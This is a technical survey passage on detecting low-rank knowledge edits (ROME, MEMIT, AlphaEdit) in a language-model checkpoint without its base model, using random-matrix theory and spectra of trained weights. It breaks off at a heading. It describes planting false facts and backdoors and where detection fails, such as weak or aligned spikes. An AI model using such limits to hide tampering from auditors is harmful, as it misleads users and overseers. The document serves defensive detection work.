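# Detecting low-rank edits in a single model checkpoint without its base model

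## What an edit adds to a weight matrix, and what a test without the original must decide

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model by directly altering a few of its weights, without training it again. It can update an outdated answer or plant a false one. The best-known methods add a small, very regular matrix to one of the model's weight matrices and save the result as a new checkpoint, the file that holds the weights. Someone who also has the base model (the checkpoint from before the edit) can find the change by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but a base-free test has only the edited checkpoint.

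### The matrix that editors change

Almost all current language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of some thousands of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to these vectors. Its attention block moves information between tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each token separately. A plain MLP block has two weight matrices. The first expands the token's vector into a longer list of activations, which pass through a nonlinear function. The second, the down-projection matrix W, turns those activations back into a vector of the original width, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Many language models use a gated variant, which *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) writes as D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux). Here x is the input, G and U are weight matrices,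 σ is the nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and D is the down-projection matrix.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed treating this matrix as a memory. The activations that enter W when the model reads the last token of a subject, say "Space Needle", form a key vector k. The output v = Wk is the value stored under that key, and it carries information about the subject. One matrix can hold many such pairs approximately. As evidence, they corrupted the subject of a sentence with noise in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, restored internal states one at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring an MLP output at the last subject token recovered 6.6 percentage points on average at the best layer, against 1.6 for attention. Editors who use this memory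 picture write to down-projection matrices, so a test can start its search there even if the picture is a poor account of how models store facts.

### Singular values and vectors

A rank-one matrix is one in which every row is a multiple of the same row. It can always take the form uvᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix M into a sum of such pieces:

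M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are v₁, v₂, …. The singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. M maps an input along v₁ to an output along u₁ and scales its length by σ₁. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The stronger component has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the weaker one has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they sum to the original matrix. A down-projection matrix splits in the same way, into thousands of components.

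### The ROME update and the strength of its spike

Meng, Bau and colleagues called their editing method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes one fact by adding one rank-one matrix to one down-projection matrix. In the notation that Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) use in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, the addition is

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk.

The vector k is the subject's key. ROME averages it over several texts that end in the subject's name, so that it depends less on the preceding words. The vector v* is the value the editor wants the matrix to return. ROME finds it by numerical search, with all weights frozen, for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer while changing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible. The residual r is v* minus the matrix's current output for k. C is the matrix KKᵀ, where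 the columns of K are keys sampled from Wikipedia text. It captures which directions ordinary keys use heavily. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number.

Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the denominator and leaves r, so (W + ΔW)k = Wk + r = v*. Many other update matrices would also give v*, but the factor C⁻¹ makes ΔW the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, in the least-squares sense.

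A rank-one component added to a matrix is a spike, and its strength θ is its single nonzero singular value. To find θ for ROME, note that any product abᵀ equals ‖a‖‖b‖ times a product of two vectors of length one. That is already a singular value decomposition with one term, so the singular value is ‖a‖‖b‖. C is symmetric, which makes kᵀC⁻¹ the same as (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Setting a = r and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k) gives

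θ = ‖r‖ · ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This follows from algebra and holds for every ROME edit. The spike points along r on the output side and along C⁻¹k, not k, on the input side. Its strength θ is proportional to the size of the residual r, so an edit that changes the output more leaves a stronger spike. Rescaling C does not change the spike. Because kᵀC⁻¹k can never exceed ‖k‖‖C⁻¹k‖, θ is at least ‖r‖/‖k‖, and it equals that value only if C⁻¹k is parallel to k. Sparing other facts therefore tends to make the spike stronger than the edit would otherwise require, which helps a detector somewhat.

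For example, let W have rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), let k = (1, 3), let C be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and let the target output be v* = (3, 19). Then Wk = (3, 6) and r = (0, 13). The vector C⁻¹k is (1, 0.75), which has length 1.25, and kᵀC⁻¹k is 3.25, so θ = 13 × 1.25 / 3.25 = 5.

| Matrix | Rows | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | (3, 0), (0, 2) | 3 and 2 |
| Spike ΔW | (0, 0), (4, 3) | 5 and 0 |
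| Edited W′ | (3, 0), (4, 5) | 6.71 and 2.24 |

The edited matrix W′ is the one decomposed earlier. None of its singular values is 5, the singular value of the spike, because the spike has mixed with the original weights. The leading singular vector of W′, about (0.71, 0.71), only roughly matches the spike's input direction, (0.8, 0.6).

Two later methods modify this procedure. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change roughly equally over several consecutive MLP layers (3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which projects the update away from the keys of knowledge it is meant to preserve, so that those keys still produce the same outputs. With either method, the rank of the change in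 a given matrix is at most the number of facts in the batch. Inserting a single fact into GPT-J with MEMIT leaves one spike in each of six matrices, and each is presumably weaker than the spike ROME would leave, because ROME makes the whole change in one matrix.

### With the base model, subtraction is enough

If W is available, the test is trivial. The difference W′ − W is ΔW, which has rank one, and every other matrix in the checkpoint is unchanged. In the toy case, the difference has singular values 5 and 0. Saving weights in low precision adds a little rounding error, but the pattern still points to an edit, because training does not normally change one matrix by a rank-one amount and leave all the others untouched.

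The difference also reveals much about the content of the edit. Sun and colleagues determined the number of edited facts from the rank of ΔW, then multiplied ΔW by C to recover the space spanned by the edited keys, and ranked candidate subjects by how closely their keys fell within it. They identified over 99% of the subjects on edited copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Their attacker had both the original and edited weights, and a candidate list guaranteed to contain the edited subjects.

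Subtracting the base model's weights is still useful when the change is less simple than a ROME edit. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed the weight difference between base models and versions fine-tuned (trained further on new data) to misbehave on a secret trigger. Monitoring activations along the leading singular vectors of that difference flagged 44% to 100% of triggered completions across 13 models, and under 1.2% of harmless inputs. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, without the base, results ranged from perfect detection to near-random depending on the model. These models were backdoored by fine-tuning, not edited with ROME, but the comparison gives some idea of how much having the base model helps.

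### When the base model is missing

Often nobody has recorded which base model a checkpoint came from. Lan, Wang and colleagues (*TensorDex*, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face as of March 2026 and found usable base-model information for only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no such information. A separate audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found a base-model tag on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. Existing tags are sometimes wrong because users copy them from other repositories or change them by hand.

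In other cases the base is known but private, for example when a developer trains a model, edits it, and publishes only the result. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes a partial solution for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it adapts. Given several LoRA fine-tunes of the same hidden model, one can solve for the weights they share. Recovering one Mistral model took eight fine-tunes. The paper describes recovery from full fine-tuning as probably the hardest case, and the method can't be applied to a single checkpoint because it relies on comparing several.

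If the editor fine-tunes the model before releasing it, the edit can be hard to detect even when the base is public. The difference from the base is then the spike plus everything the fine-tuning changed, so it no longer has rank one. Fine-tuning removes some edits, but others still work. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports very uneven results across 254 configurations. After 100 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 99% to 98% in GPT-J but from 86% to 23% in Llama 2. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts are more fragile than facts from the original training, around 80% of which survived.

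When the base is public but unnamed, the obvious first step is to find it. Lineage fingerprints do this by comparing checkpoints through features that fine-tuning barely changes. GhostSpec, described in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), multiplies pairs of attention matrices, takes the singular values of each product, rescales them and compares them layer by layer. It uses products because they stay the same when someone rescales or reorders the separate matrices without changing what the model does. On a scale from 0 to 1, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored 0.98 and 0.95 against their base. Of two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.00, while OPT-6.7b was less clearly separated at 0.50. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a similar fingerprint from the gate matrices of the MLP block.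 *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cautions that fingerprints that reduce the weights to coarse summary statistics can fail to tell models apart.

None of these results comes from checkpoints edited with ROME, but we can predict GhostSpec's result from its design. GhostSpec computes its fingerprint from the attention matrices, which ROME does not change, so an edited checkpoint has exactly the same fingerprint as its base. GhostSpec should therefore find the base easily, but it cannot reveal the edit by itself. The next step is to subtract the candidate base's weights from the checkpoint's. A rank-one difference in only one matrix would both confirm the base and reveal the edit.

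The candidate must be the exact base, though. If a fingerprint leads to a sibling or an earlier version, subtracting that model's weights leaves a difference full of ordinary training changes. The lineage tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) named the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its benchmark, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. However, it declares a tie when a fine-tune matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, and it can only name the 37 bases in its database. It can't help when the base is private or when a model was trained from scratch and edited before release, so these are the cases that need a base-free test.

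### Whether, where and what

Someone who asks whether a model has been edited may want to know whether the checkpoint contains an edit, which layer holds it, or what fact it changed. Tests on weight matrices without the base model can help answer the first two questions. An edit may involve more than one layer. MEMIT edits several by design, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, wrote the same fact into as many as six layers of GPT-J to help the model combine it with other facts.

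Recovering the content of an edit is a separate task from detecting it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formally define this problem for someone who has the edited matrix and the model's other, unedited weights, but neither the original matrix nor any part of the edited fact. They trained a model to name the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, with considerable success. Their method starts from a matrix already known to be edited, so a separate test must first determine whether the model was edited and where.

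Other detectors examine the model's responses to prompts instead of its weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model with a fact and classifies the response as edited or unedited. The classifier uses the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. This works because an edited model tends to assign unusually high probability to the planted answer. With only 126 training examples, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 98% on ROME edits in GPT-J. On edits made with MEND, which uses an auxiliary network to compute the weight change, the score fell as low as 54%.

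These results come from edited models, and the test itself runs without base weights. It does need a list of suspected facts, a requirement that Youssef and colleagues themselves later called highly impractical. A user who does not think to ask about an obscure company will miss a falsehood planted about it. Training the classifier also requires examples of edits, either from the suspect model or from another model built on the same foundation, so the user must at least know the model family. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves the question of whether a model has been edited at all to future work.

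### The base-free problem as a hypothesis test

A weight-based test can address that question without a list of facts. Its null hypothesis is that nobody has edited the matrix, and its statistic is a single number computed from the matrix, such as the largest singular value of W′. The null distribution describes the values the statistic takes on unedited matrices. The tester fixes a threshold in advance and flags any matrix whose statistic exceeds it. The false-positive rate is the share of unedited matrices that get flagged, and the power is the share of edited ones. Raising the threshold lowers both. Power also depends on θ, because a strong spike may be detectable when a weak one is not.

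It is important to specify whether a false-positive rate is per matrix or per checkpoint. A checkpoint contains dozens of down-projection matrices, so if one flagged matrix is enough to classify the whole checkpoint as edited, the false-positive rate per checkpoint will be higher than the rate per matrix.

The difficult part is choosing the null distribution. Any matrix can be written as a spike plus some other matrix, because subtracting any spike leaves a possible original. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) could be the edited W′ of the toy case or an unedited matrix, and no calculation on its four entries can determine which. A base-free test therefore depends entirely on what it assumes unedited matrices look like.

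Lineage testing avoids this difficulty. The null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues is that two models started from independent random weights. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP block does not change what the model computes, and ordinary training favors no ordering, so each reordered copy of a model is as likely as the original. Comparing the real pair with many reordered copies gives an exact p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a match at least that close. Among 210 pairs of models, the method identified all 69 that shared an origin.

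Reordering the hidden units can't provide a null distribution for a single matrix, because it only reorders the columns of W′ and leaves every singular value unchanged, whether or not the matrix was edited. The null distribution has to come from either a mathematical model of an unedited matrix or measurements on real matrices known to be unedited. The simplest mathematical model is a matrix whose entries are independent random numbers.

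## When an added rank-one component separates from a random matrix

Let X be an n × m matrix, with n ≤ m, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m. Suppose we add a spike θuvᵀ to X, where u and v are unit vectors. For very large matrices, random matrix theory gives the exact value of θ at which the spike becomes visible in the singular values. This threshold is a sensible first guess at the smallest edit a test can detect without the base model, but it comes from theorems about random matrices, not measurements on edited checkpoints.

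### The singular values of pure noise

Each row of X has length close to 1. If the rows were also exactly perpendicular, every singular value would equal 1. Random rows are only nearly perpendicular, and with thousands of them the small overlaps add up and push the singular values to either side of 1. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how far. As n and m grow with the ratio c = n/m held fixed, the singular values settle into the density

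f(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for x between 1 − √c and 1 + √c,

with nothing outside that range. This is the bulk, and its edge is 1 + √c. A long, thin matrix has a small c and a narrow bulk, while a square one has singular values all the way from 0 to 2.

The spread of a random matrix's singular values is easy to mistake for structure. The review *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives the example of ten observations of ten independent variables, each with variance 1, so the true covariance matrix has all its eigenvalues equal to 1. In a typical sample, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix (the squared singular values of the suitably scaled data) ranged from 0.003 to 3.07.

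In a finite matrix, the largest singular value can fall slightly above or below the edge. Its square has a center of (√n + √m)²/m and a scale of (√n + √m)(1/√n + 1/√m)^(1/3)/m. The square minus its center, divided by the scale, follows a fixed distribution called the Tracy-Widom law. The scale shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), faster than the n^(−1/2) of averages, because neighboring singular values repel one another, which limits how much the largest one varies.

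The Tracy-Widom law lets us test whether an eigenvalue is too far beyond the edge to be plausible as noise, with a known false-positive rate per matrix. In the ten-by-ten example, the edge is 4. An observed eigenvalue of 4.25 is beyond it, but pure noise produces a larger one about 6% of the time, so the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

### The critical strength

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied data whose true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue ℓ larger than the rest, which all equal 1. The largest sample eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk when ℓ is below 1 + √c, as it would if ℓ were 1, and separates from the bulk once ℓ passes that value. This sharp change is now usually called the BBP transition, after the three authors' initials. They proved the result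 for complex-valued data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein proved the real case in 2006 (recounted in Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018, *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*).

An edit adds a fixed matrix to the weights, which is a slightly different model. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, solved it. For the Gaussian matrix X their results are:

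- The critical strength is c^(1/4). A spike with θ at or below it leaves the top singular value at the edge, 1 + √c.
- A stronger spike produces an outlier at √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ.
- The squared overlap (squared cosine of the angle) between u and the outlier's left singular vector is 1 − c(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + c)).
- The squared overlap between v and the right singular vector is 1 − (c + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1)).

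Below the critical strength, both overlaps are zero in the limit, so the top singular vectors carry no information about the spike's direction.

The transition follows from one equation. For large matrices, a value z outside the bulk is a singular value of X + θuvᵀ only if D(z) = 1/θ², where D(z) is the product of two averages. The first is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the n singular values σᵢ of X. The second is the same average over m values, the n singular values plus m − n zeros. D(z) decreases as z moves away from the bulk, so its maximum outside the bulk is its value at the edge, 1/√c. If θ is smaller than c^(1/4), then 1/θ² exceeds this maximum and the equation has no solution. If θ is larger, there is exactly one solution, and solving for z gives the outlier position above. Setting ℓ = 1 + θ² and squaring that position gives Baik and colleagues' formula for the detached eigenvalue,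 ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)), so the two models agree.

A spike weaker than the edge can still produce an outlier. The top singular value of a matrix M is the largest value of aᵀMb over all pairs of unit vectors a and b. In pure noise, this maximum is the edge, 1 + √c. After the edit, a and b can align partly with the spike and partly with a favorable direction in the noise, so both contribute to aᵀMb. The critical strength, c^(1/4), is never more than half the edge, and it equals half only for square matrices.

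### A matrix of 4,096 by 14,336

The down-projection matrices of Llama-3-8B have 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so c is 2/7, or about 0.286. A Gaussian matrix of this shape has its bulk between 0.47 and 1.53. The critical strength is 0.73, a little under half the bulk's upper edge. The matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about √4096 = 64, so a spike at the critical strength has about 1.1% of the matrix's norm. The table gives the large-matrix limits for spikes of several strengths. For a down-projection matrix, u is the output side of the spike and v is the input side.

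| Spike strength θ | Top singular value | Squared overlap with u | Squared overlap with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.53 (the edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The outlier is always larger than θ, so it overstates the strength of the spike, noticeably when the spike is weak. The output direction is easier to recover than the input direction because it has fewer coordinates. For a ROME edit, the output direction is the direction of the residual r.

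Under the Tracy-Widom approximation, the top singular value of pure noise at this size averages about 1.533, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015. A threshold of 1.536 would flag 5% of pure-noise matrices, and a threshold of 1.538 only 0.1%. If the 32 down-projection matrices of Llama-3-8B were independent noise matrices, the lower threshold would flag about 81% of unedited checkpoints and the higher one about 3%. The higher threshold loses almost no power, since a spike of strength θ = 1 already produces an outlier at 1.60, more than fifty Tracy-Widom units past the edge. Detection is uncertain only in a narrow range of strengths just above 0.73. At θ = 0.8, the predicted outlier is about five units past the edge, close enough for finite-size effects to matter.

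Real weights do not have variance 1/m, so the edge and critical strength must be rescaled. If the entries have standard deviation s, the edge is s(√n + √m) and the critical strength is s(nm)^(1/4), or about 184s and 88s at this size. Since a ROME spike has strength at least ‖r‖/‖k‖, any edit to Gaussian weights with that ratio comfortably above 88s would produce an outlier. The critical strength grows with the size of the matrix, but as a share of the Frobenius norm it shrinks as (nm)^(−1/4).

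### What is left below the critical strength

A spike that produces no outlier still disturbs the spectrum slightly. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, worked out how much a test can get from that disturbance, and called the phrase "impossibility threshold" overly pessimistic. They used the covariance model, with a spike in an unknown direction and Gaussian data. Below the critical strength, a test based on the largest eigenvalue has power equal to its false-positive rate, so it does no better than flagging matrices at random. A test that uses all the eigenvalues does better. In terms of θ, the best power that any such test can reach at false-positive rate α is

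1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √(−½ ln(1 − θ⁴/c))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The information sits in small deviations of the whole bulk from the Marchenko-Pastur law. The optimal statistic sums the logarithm of z₀ − λ over the eigenvalues λ, where z₀ is the point at which the outlier formula would have put the spike had it been strong enough.

For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix and a false-positive rate of 5% per matrix, this formula gives a power of 10% at θ = 0.5, 25% at θ = 0.7 and 48% at θ = 0.73, just below the critical value. If the tester has to estimate the noise level from the same matrix, as with a checkpoint, the corresponding formula gives 6%, 17% and 42%. Simpler statistics have less power. John's test measures how far the eigenvalues scatter around their mean, and by the formula of Onatski and colleagues, its power never exceeds 13% below the critical strength.

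These results carry over to a spike added to a rectangular matrix. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (El Alaoui and Jordan, 2018) shows the same limiting behavior for the likelihood ratio, the statistic used by the best possible test, when the entries of u and v are independent and bounded. The theorem holds up to the critical strength when the entries are plus or minus a constant, but it is proved only for weaker spikes when they follow other distributions. At θ = 0.7, the best test's false-positive and miss rates add up to about 63%, compared with 100% for guessing. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (Jung, Chung and Lee, 2023) constructs a practical test from sums over the whole spectrum. The test doesn't require knowing the spike's distribution, and its error is optimal when the noise is Gaussian.

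Perry and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise and a spike direction drawn uniformly at random, no test can reliably detect a spike below the critical strength, even if it uses more than the spectrum. Reliable detection here means that both error rates go to zero as the matrices grow. Their argument uses the ratio of each matrix's probability with the spike to its probability without it. If the average square of this ratio over pure-noise matrices stays bounded as the matrices grow, then any event whose probability goes to zero in pure noise also has probability going to zero in spiked matrices. A test whose false-positive rate goes to zero therefore also has power going to zero. *Testing in high-dimensional spiked models* (2015) finds the same boundary for eigenvalue-based tests in a wider family of models. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) adds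 that a large class of efficient algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials, fails below the transition under mild assumptions about the spike.

The remaining power is unlikely to help screen a checkpoint. With dozens of matrices to check, the false-positive rate per matrix has to be far below 5%. At 0.1%, the best possible power against a spike of strength 0.7 drops to under 2%. The evidence is also only a shift of order one in a sum over 4,096 singular values, and even a slight error in the shape the null model assumes for the bulk would shift that sum by more.

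When the noise is not Gaussian, a tester can lower the detection threshold by transforming the suspect matrix before computing its singular values. If the entries of X are independent draws from a density g, the tester replaces each entry w of the suspect matrix with −g′(w)/g(w). This gives more weight to entries where the density changes steeply, which is where a small shift is most noticeable. For Gaussian noise, the transformation only rescales the matrix, so it doesn't improve detection. Perry and colleagues proved that for other noise distributions, under mild conditions, it strictly improves detection in symmetric matrices. Jung and colleagues extended the method to higher-rank spikes in both symmetric and rectangular matrices. The method requires independent entries and knowledge of g.

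### When the tester knows where to look

All of these limits assume that the direction of the spike is unknown. A tester who has a particular u and v to check can detect much weaker spikes. Once u and v are fixed, the likelihood formula of El Alaoui and Jordan depends on the suspect matrix W′ only through uᵀW′v. For pure noise, this number is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, and a spike of strength θ in that direction shifts it by θ. With m = 14,336 columns, the standard deviation is 0.0084, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power needs a spike of about 0.027, roughly 1/27 of the critical strength of 0.73. The detectable strength keeps shrinking as m grows, so there is no fixed threshold.

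The top singular value is this same statistic maximized over every possible pair of directions. Noise typically reaches 0.0084 for a single pair and 1.53 for the maximum over all pairs. Most of the difficulty of base-free detection in this model comes from searching over all pairs, so even a long list of candidate pairs makes detection much easier. With a million candidates and a correction for testing them all, the required strength rises only to about 0.06.

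For a ROME edit, a tester who suspects a particular subject can compute the spike's input direction v from the edited checkpoint, apart from small differences in the texts over which ROME averages the key. This direction is the normalized C⁻¹k, where k is the subject's key and C is the matrix of key statistics. Both depend on weights that come before the edited matrix, and ROME does not change those weights. The tester does not know the output direction r, because it depends on the planted answer. The natural statistic is then the squared length of W′v. In pure noise it stays close to c, with a standard deviation of √(2n)/m, or 0.0063, and the spike adds about θ². The tester can therefore detect a spike of about 0.14, roughly a fifth of the critical strength.

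This calculation assumes Gaussian noise, so the same figure may not hold for a language model. Training shapes a down-projection matrix and its keys together, so the length of Wv for a real key may not be close to √c even in an unedited model. A tester would probably have to compare the suspected subject with many others.

Partial knowledge can also help. *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model* (2026) notes that the BBP threshold becomes less useful when something is known about the spike in advance, for example that most of its entries are zero.

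### Assumptions that a trained matrix breaks

The Gaussian formulas assume independent entries. Training updates all the weights in a matrix together on the same data, so the entries become correlated, and some of the learned structure consists of strong components that resemble spikes. The formulas also require entries with light tails. According to *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, the largest eigenvalues behave very differently when the entries follow a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. With such heavy tails, a few huge weights can create outliers by themselves, and the Tracy-Widom thresholds no longer give their nominal false-positive rate.

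The formulas also assume a single noise level, but training does not force every row and column of a weight matrix to have the same scale. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) examines symmetric matrices in which the variance differs from entry to entry. More variation raised the critical signal-to-noise ratio over much of the range studied, making the spike harder to find, but lowered it in some cases. A tester who uses an average variance in the formula could therefore estimate a threshold that is too low or too high. *Low-rank Matrix Estimation with Inhomogeneous Noise* (2022) shows that the condition for an outlier depends on the whole pattern of variances, and that with unequal variances some spikes are detectable in principle even though they produce no outlier.

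The last assumption is that the spike is in a random position relative to the matrix. This holds for any fixed spike added to Gaussian noise, because the noise has no preferred directions. A trained matrix does have preferred directions, and the spike might line up with them. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) describes the extreme case for symmetric matrices, in which the original and the added matrix share their eigenvectors and their eigenvalues simply add. Singular values also add when the two matrices share their singular vectors. In the 4,096 by 14,336 example, a spike of strength 0.9 that lined up with a component of strength 0.5 would raise it to 1.4 and leave it inside the bulk, although 0.9 is well above the critical strength. A spike of strength 0.1, far below the threshold, would produce a clear outlier if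 it lined up with the top component, pushing it from 1.53 to 1.63. ROME computes its spike from the matrix it edits and from keys that the matrix was trained to process, so the spike is not guaranteed to point in a random direction.

Measurements of trained networks show departures from the random-matrix model. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) compares the weights of small trained image classifiers with the random matrices from which training began. In its main example, most singular values followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve, but only when the curve had an extra free parameter. Several singular values were also larger than any in the random matrix, even though nobody had edited the network.

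## What the spectra of trained matrices look like before any edit

Training also produces outliers, so a test without the base model depends on knowing how many outliers unedited matrices have, how large they are, and which layers they appear in. Researchers have measured this mostly on image classifiers and on the attention matrices of language models, and less on the down-projection matrices that editing methods change. None of these measurements involved edited checkpoints.

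### A random bulk with a few large values

Thamm and colleagues found several unusually large singular values in a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. They also tested whether the rest of the spectrum was random, using properties that don't depend on the exact shape of the bulk. One is the gap between neighboring singular values. In a random matrix, these gaps are rarely tiny, and they follow a known distribution once the values are rescaled to an even density. The gaps in the trained matrix fit that distribution well (p = 0.40), as did those in the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG, two much larger image classifiers.

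In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector follow a Gaussian distribution. Most singular vectors of the trained matrix passed a test for this, but those with the largest singular values tended to fail. What the network learned was therefore mostly in its top components, where a strong edit would also appear. A clearly non-random pattern in a top singular vector may come from the network's original training rather than from an edit.

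Training can also change a matrix without visibly changing its spectrum. Thamm and colleagues trained another copy of the classifier so that it learned while its weights barely moved. The spectrum of its second layer stayed almost exactly as random as at the start, yet the network reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% under normal training. Restoring the initial weights in that layer alone lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the small change mattered, but it was too weak relative to the random weights to show up in any of the spectral statistics. They did find a low-rank part in the difference between the trained and initial matrices, but a tester without the base model can't compute that difference.

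### Attention and MLP matrices in transformers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, extended this kind of analysis to three transformers: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each type of weight matrix with the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and the types differed considerably. The table gives their results for block 10 of Pythia and Llama. "Small outliers" are singular values below the bulk.

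| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value (attention) | Large outliers | Large outliers, plus small ones in key and value |
| Attention output | No significant outliers | No significant outliers |
| Up-projection (MLP) | Large and small outliers | Large and small outliers |
| Gate (MLP) | None in this architecture | Large and small outliers |
| Down-projection (MLP) | Large and small outliers | No small outliers |

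The spectrum also varies with a matrix's depth in the network. In Pythia, the value matrix in block 20 had many more large singular values than the one in block 2. Staats and colleagues suggest that matrices near the input learn less because they receive weaker training signals.

They also checked whether the outliers were related to the data. For each matrix, they recorded the activations that enter it while the model reads ordinary text and found the principal directions along which those activations vary. They measured how closely each right singular vector, an input direction of the matrix, matched any of these. Vectors in the bulk matched poorly, but outliers usually matched well, including those at both ends of the spectrum in Pythia's down-projection. In Llama's block 10, the down-projection showed hardly any match, possibly because the gated design makes some of its weights redundant.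 In block 5, the down-projection's singular vectors with the smallest singular values did match the data, so what is normal can vary between blocks even for one type of matrix in one model.

The activations that enter a down-projection matrix are ROME's keys, and the factor C⁻¹ in ROME's spike shrinks its components along the directions in which those activations are typically largest. If natural outliers tend to align with these directions, the spike would tend to point away from the outliers, which might help distinguish the two. The overlap measurements don't establish that natural outliers align this way, because they record only the best match among all the principal directions, regardless of how large the activations are along the matching direction.

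Models also rely on their natural outliers. Staats and colleagues zeroed a tenth of the singular values in every Pythia matrix of a given type and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth had a big effect for every type. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. A tester who deletes a suspicious matrix's top components to remove an edit therefore can't expect the model to keep working.

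The number of outliers depends heavily on where one puts the edge. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in the attention matrices, but not the MLP matrices, of 11 models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values. In LLaMA-3-8B, the average value matrix, which is smaller, had 219 among its 1,024.

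Much of the first number comes from how the noise was estimated. The estimate is the median squared singular value divided by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. With the usual Marchenko-Pastur formula, this puts the edge for a square matrix at twice the median squared singular value, but the true edge for a square Gaussian matrix is about six times the median. The rule would therefore count about 31% of the singular values of pure noise as outliers, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096. LLaMA-2's query matrices have more outliers than that, but the excess is much smaller than the raw count suggests.

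Dewage and colleagues also zeroed all the outliers in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 81% to 26%, about the level of guessing. A large drop is not very surprising, because the deleted components made up around 85% of the squared norm of the query and output matrices. In LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, the singular values below the edge are clearly not just noise either. Zeroing 7,013 of them cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66% to 25%, also about the level of guessing.

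### Heavy-tailed spectra have no edge

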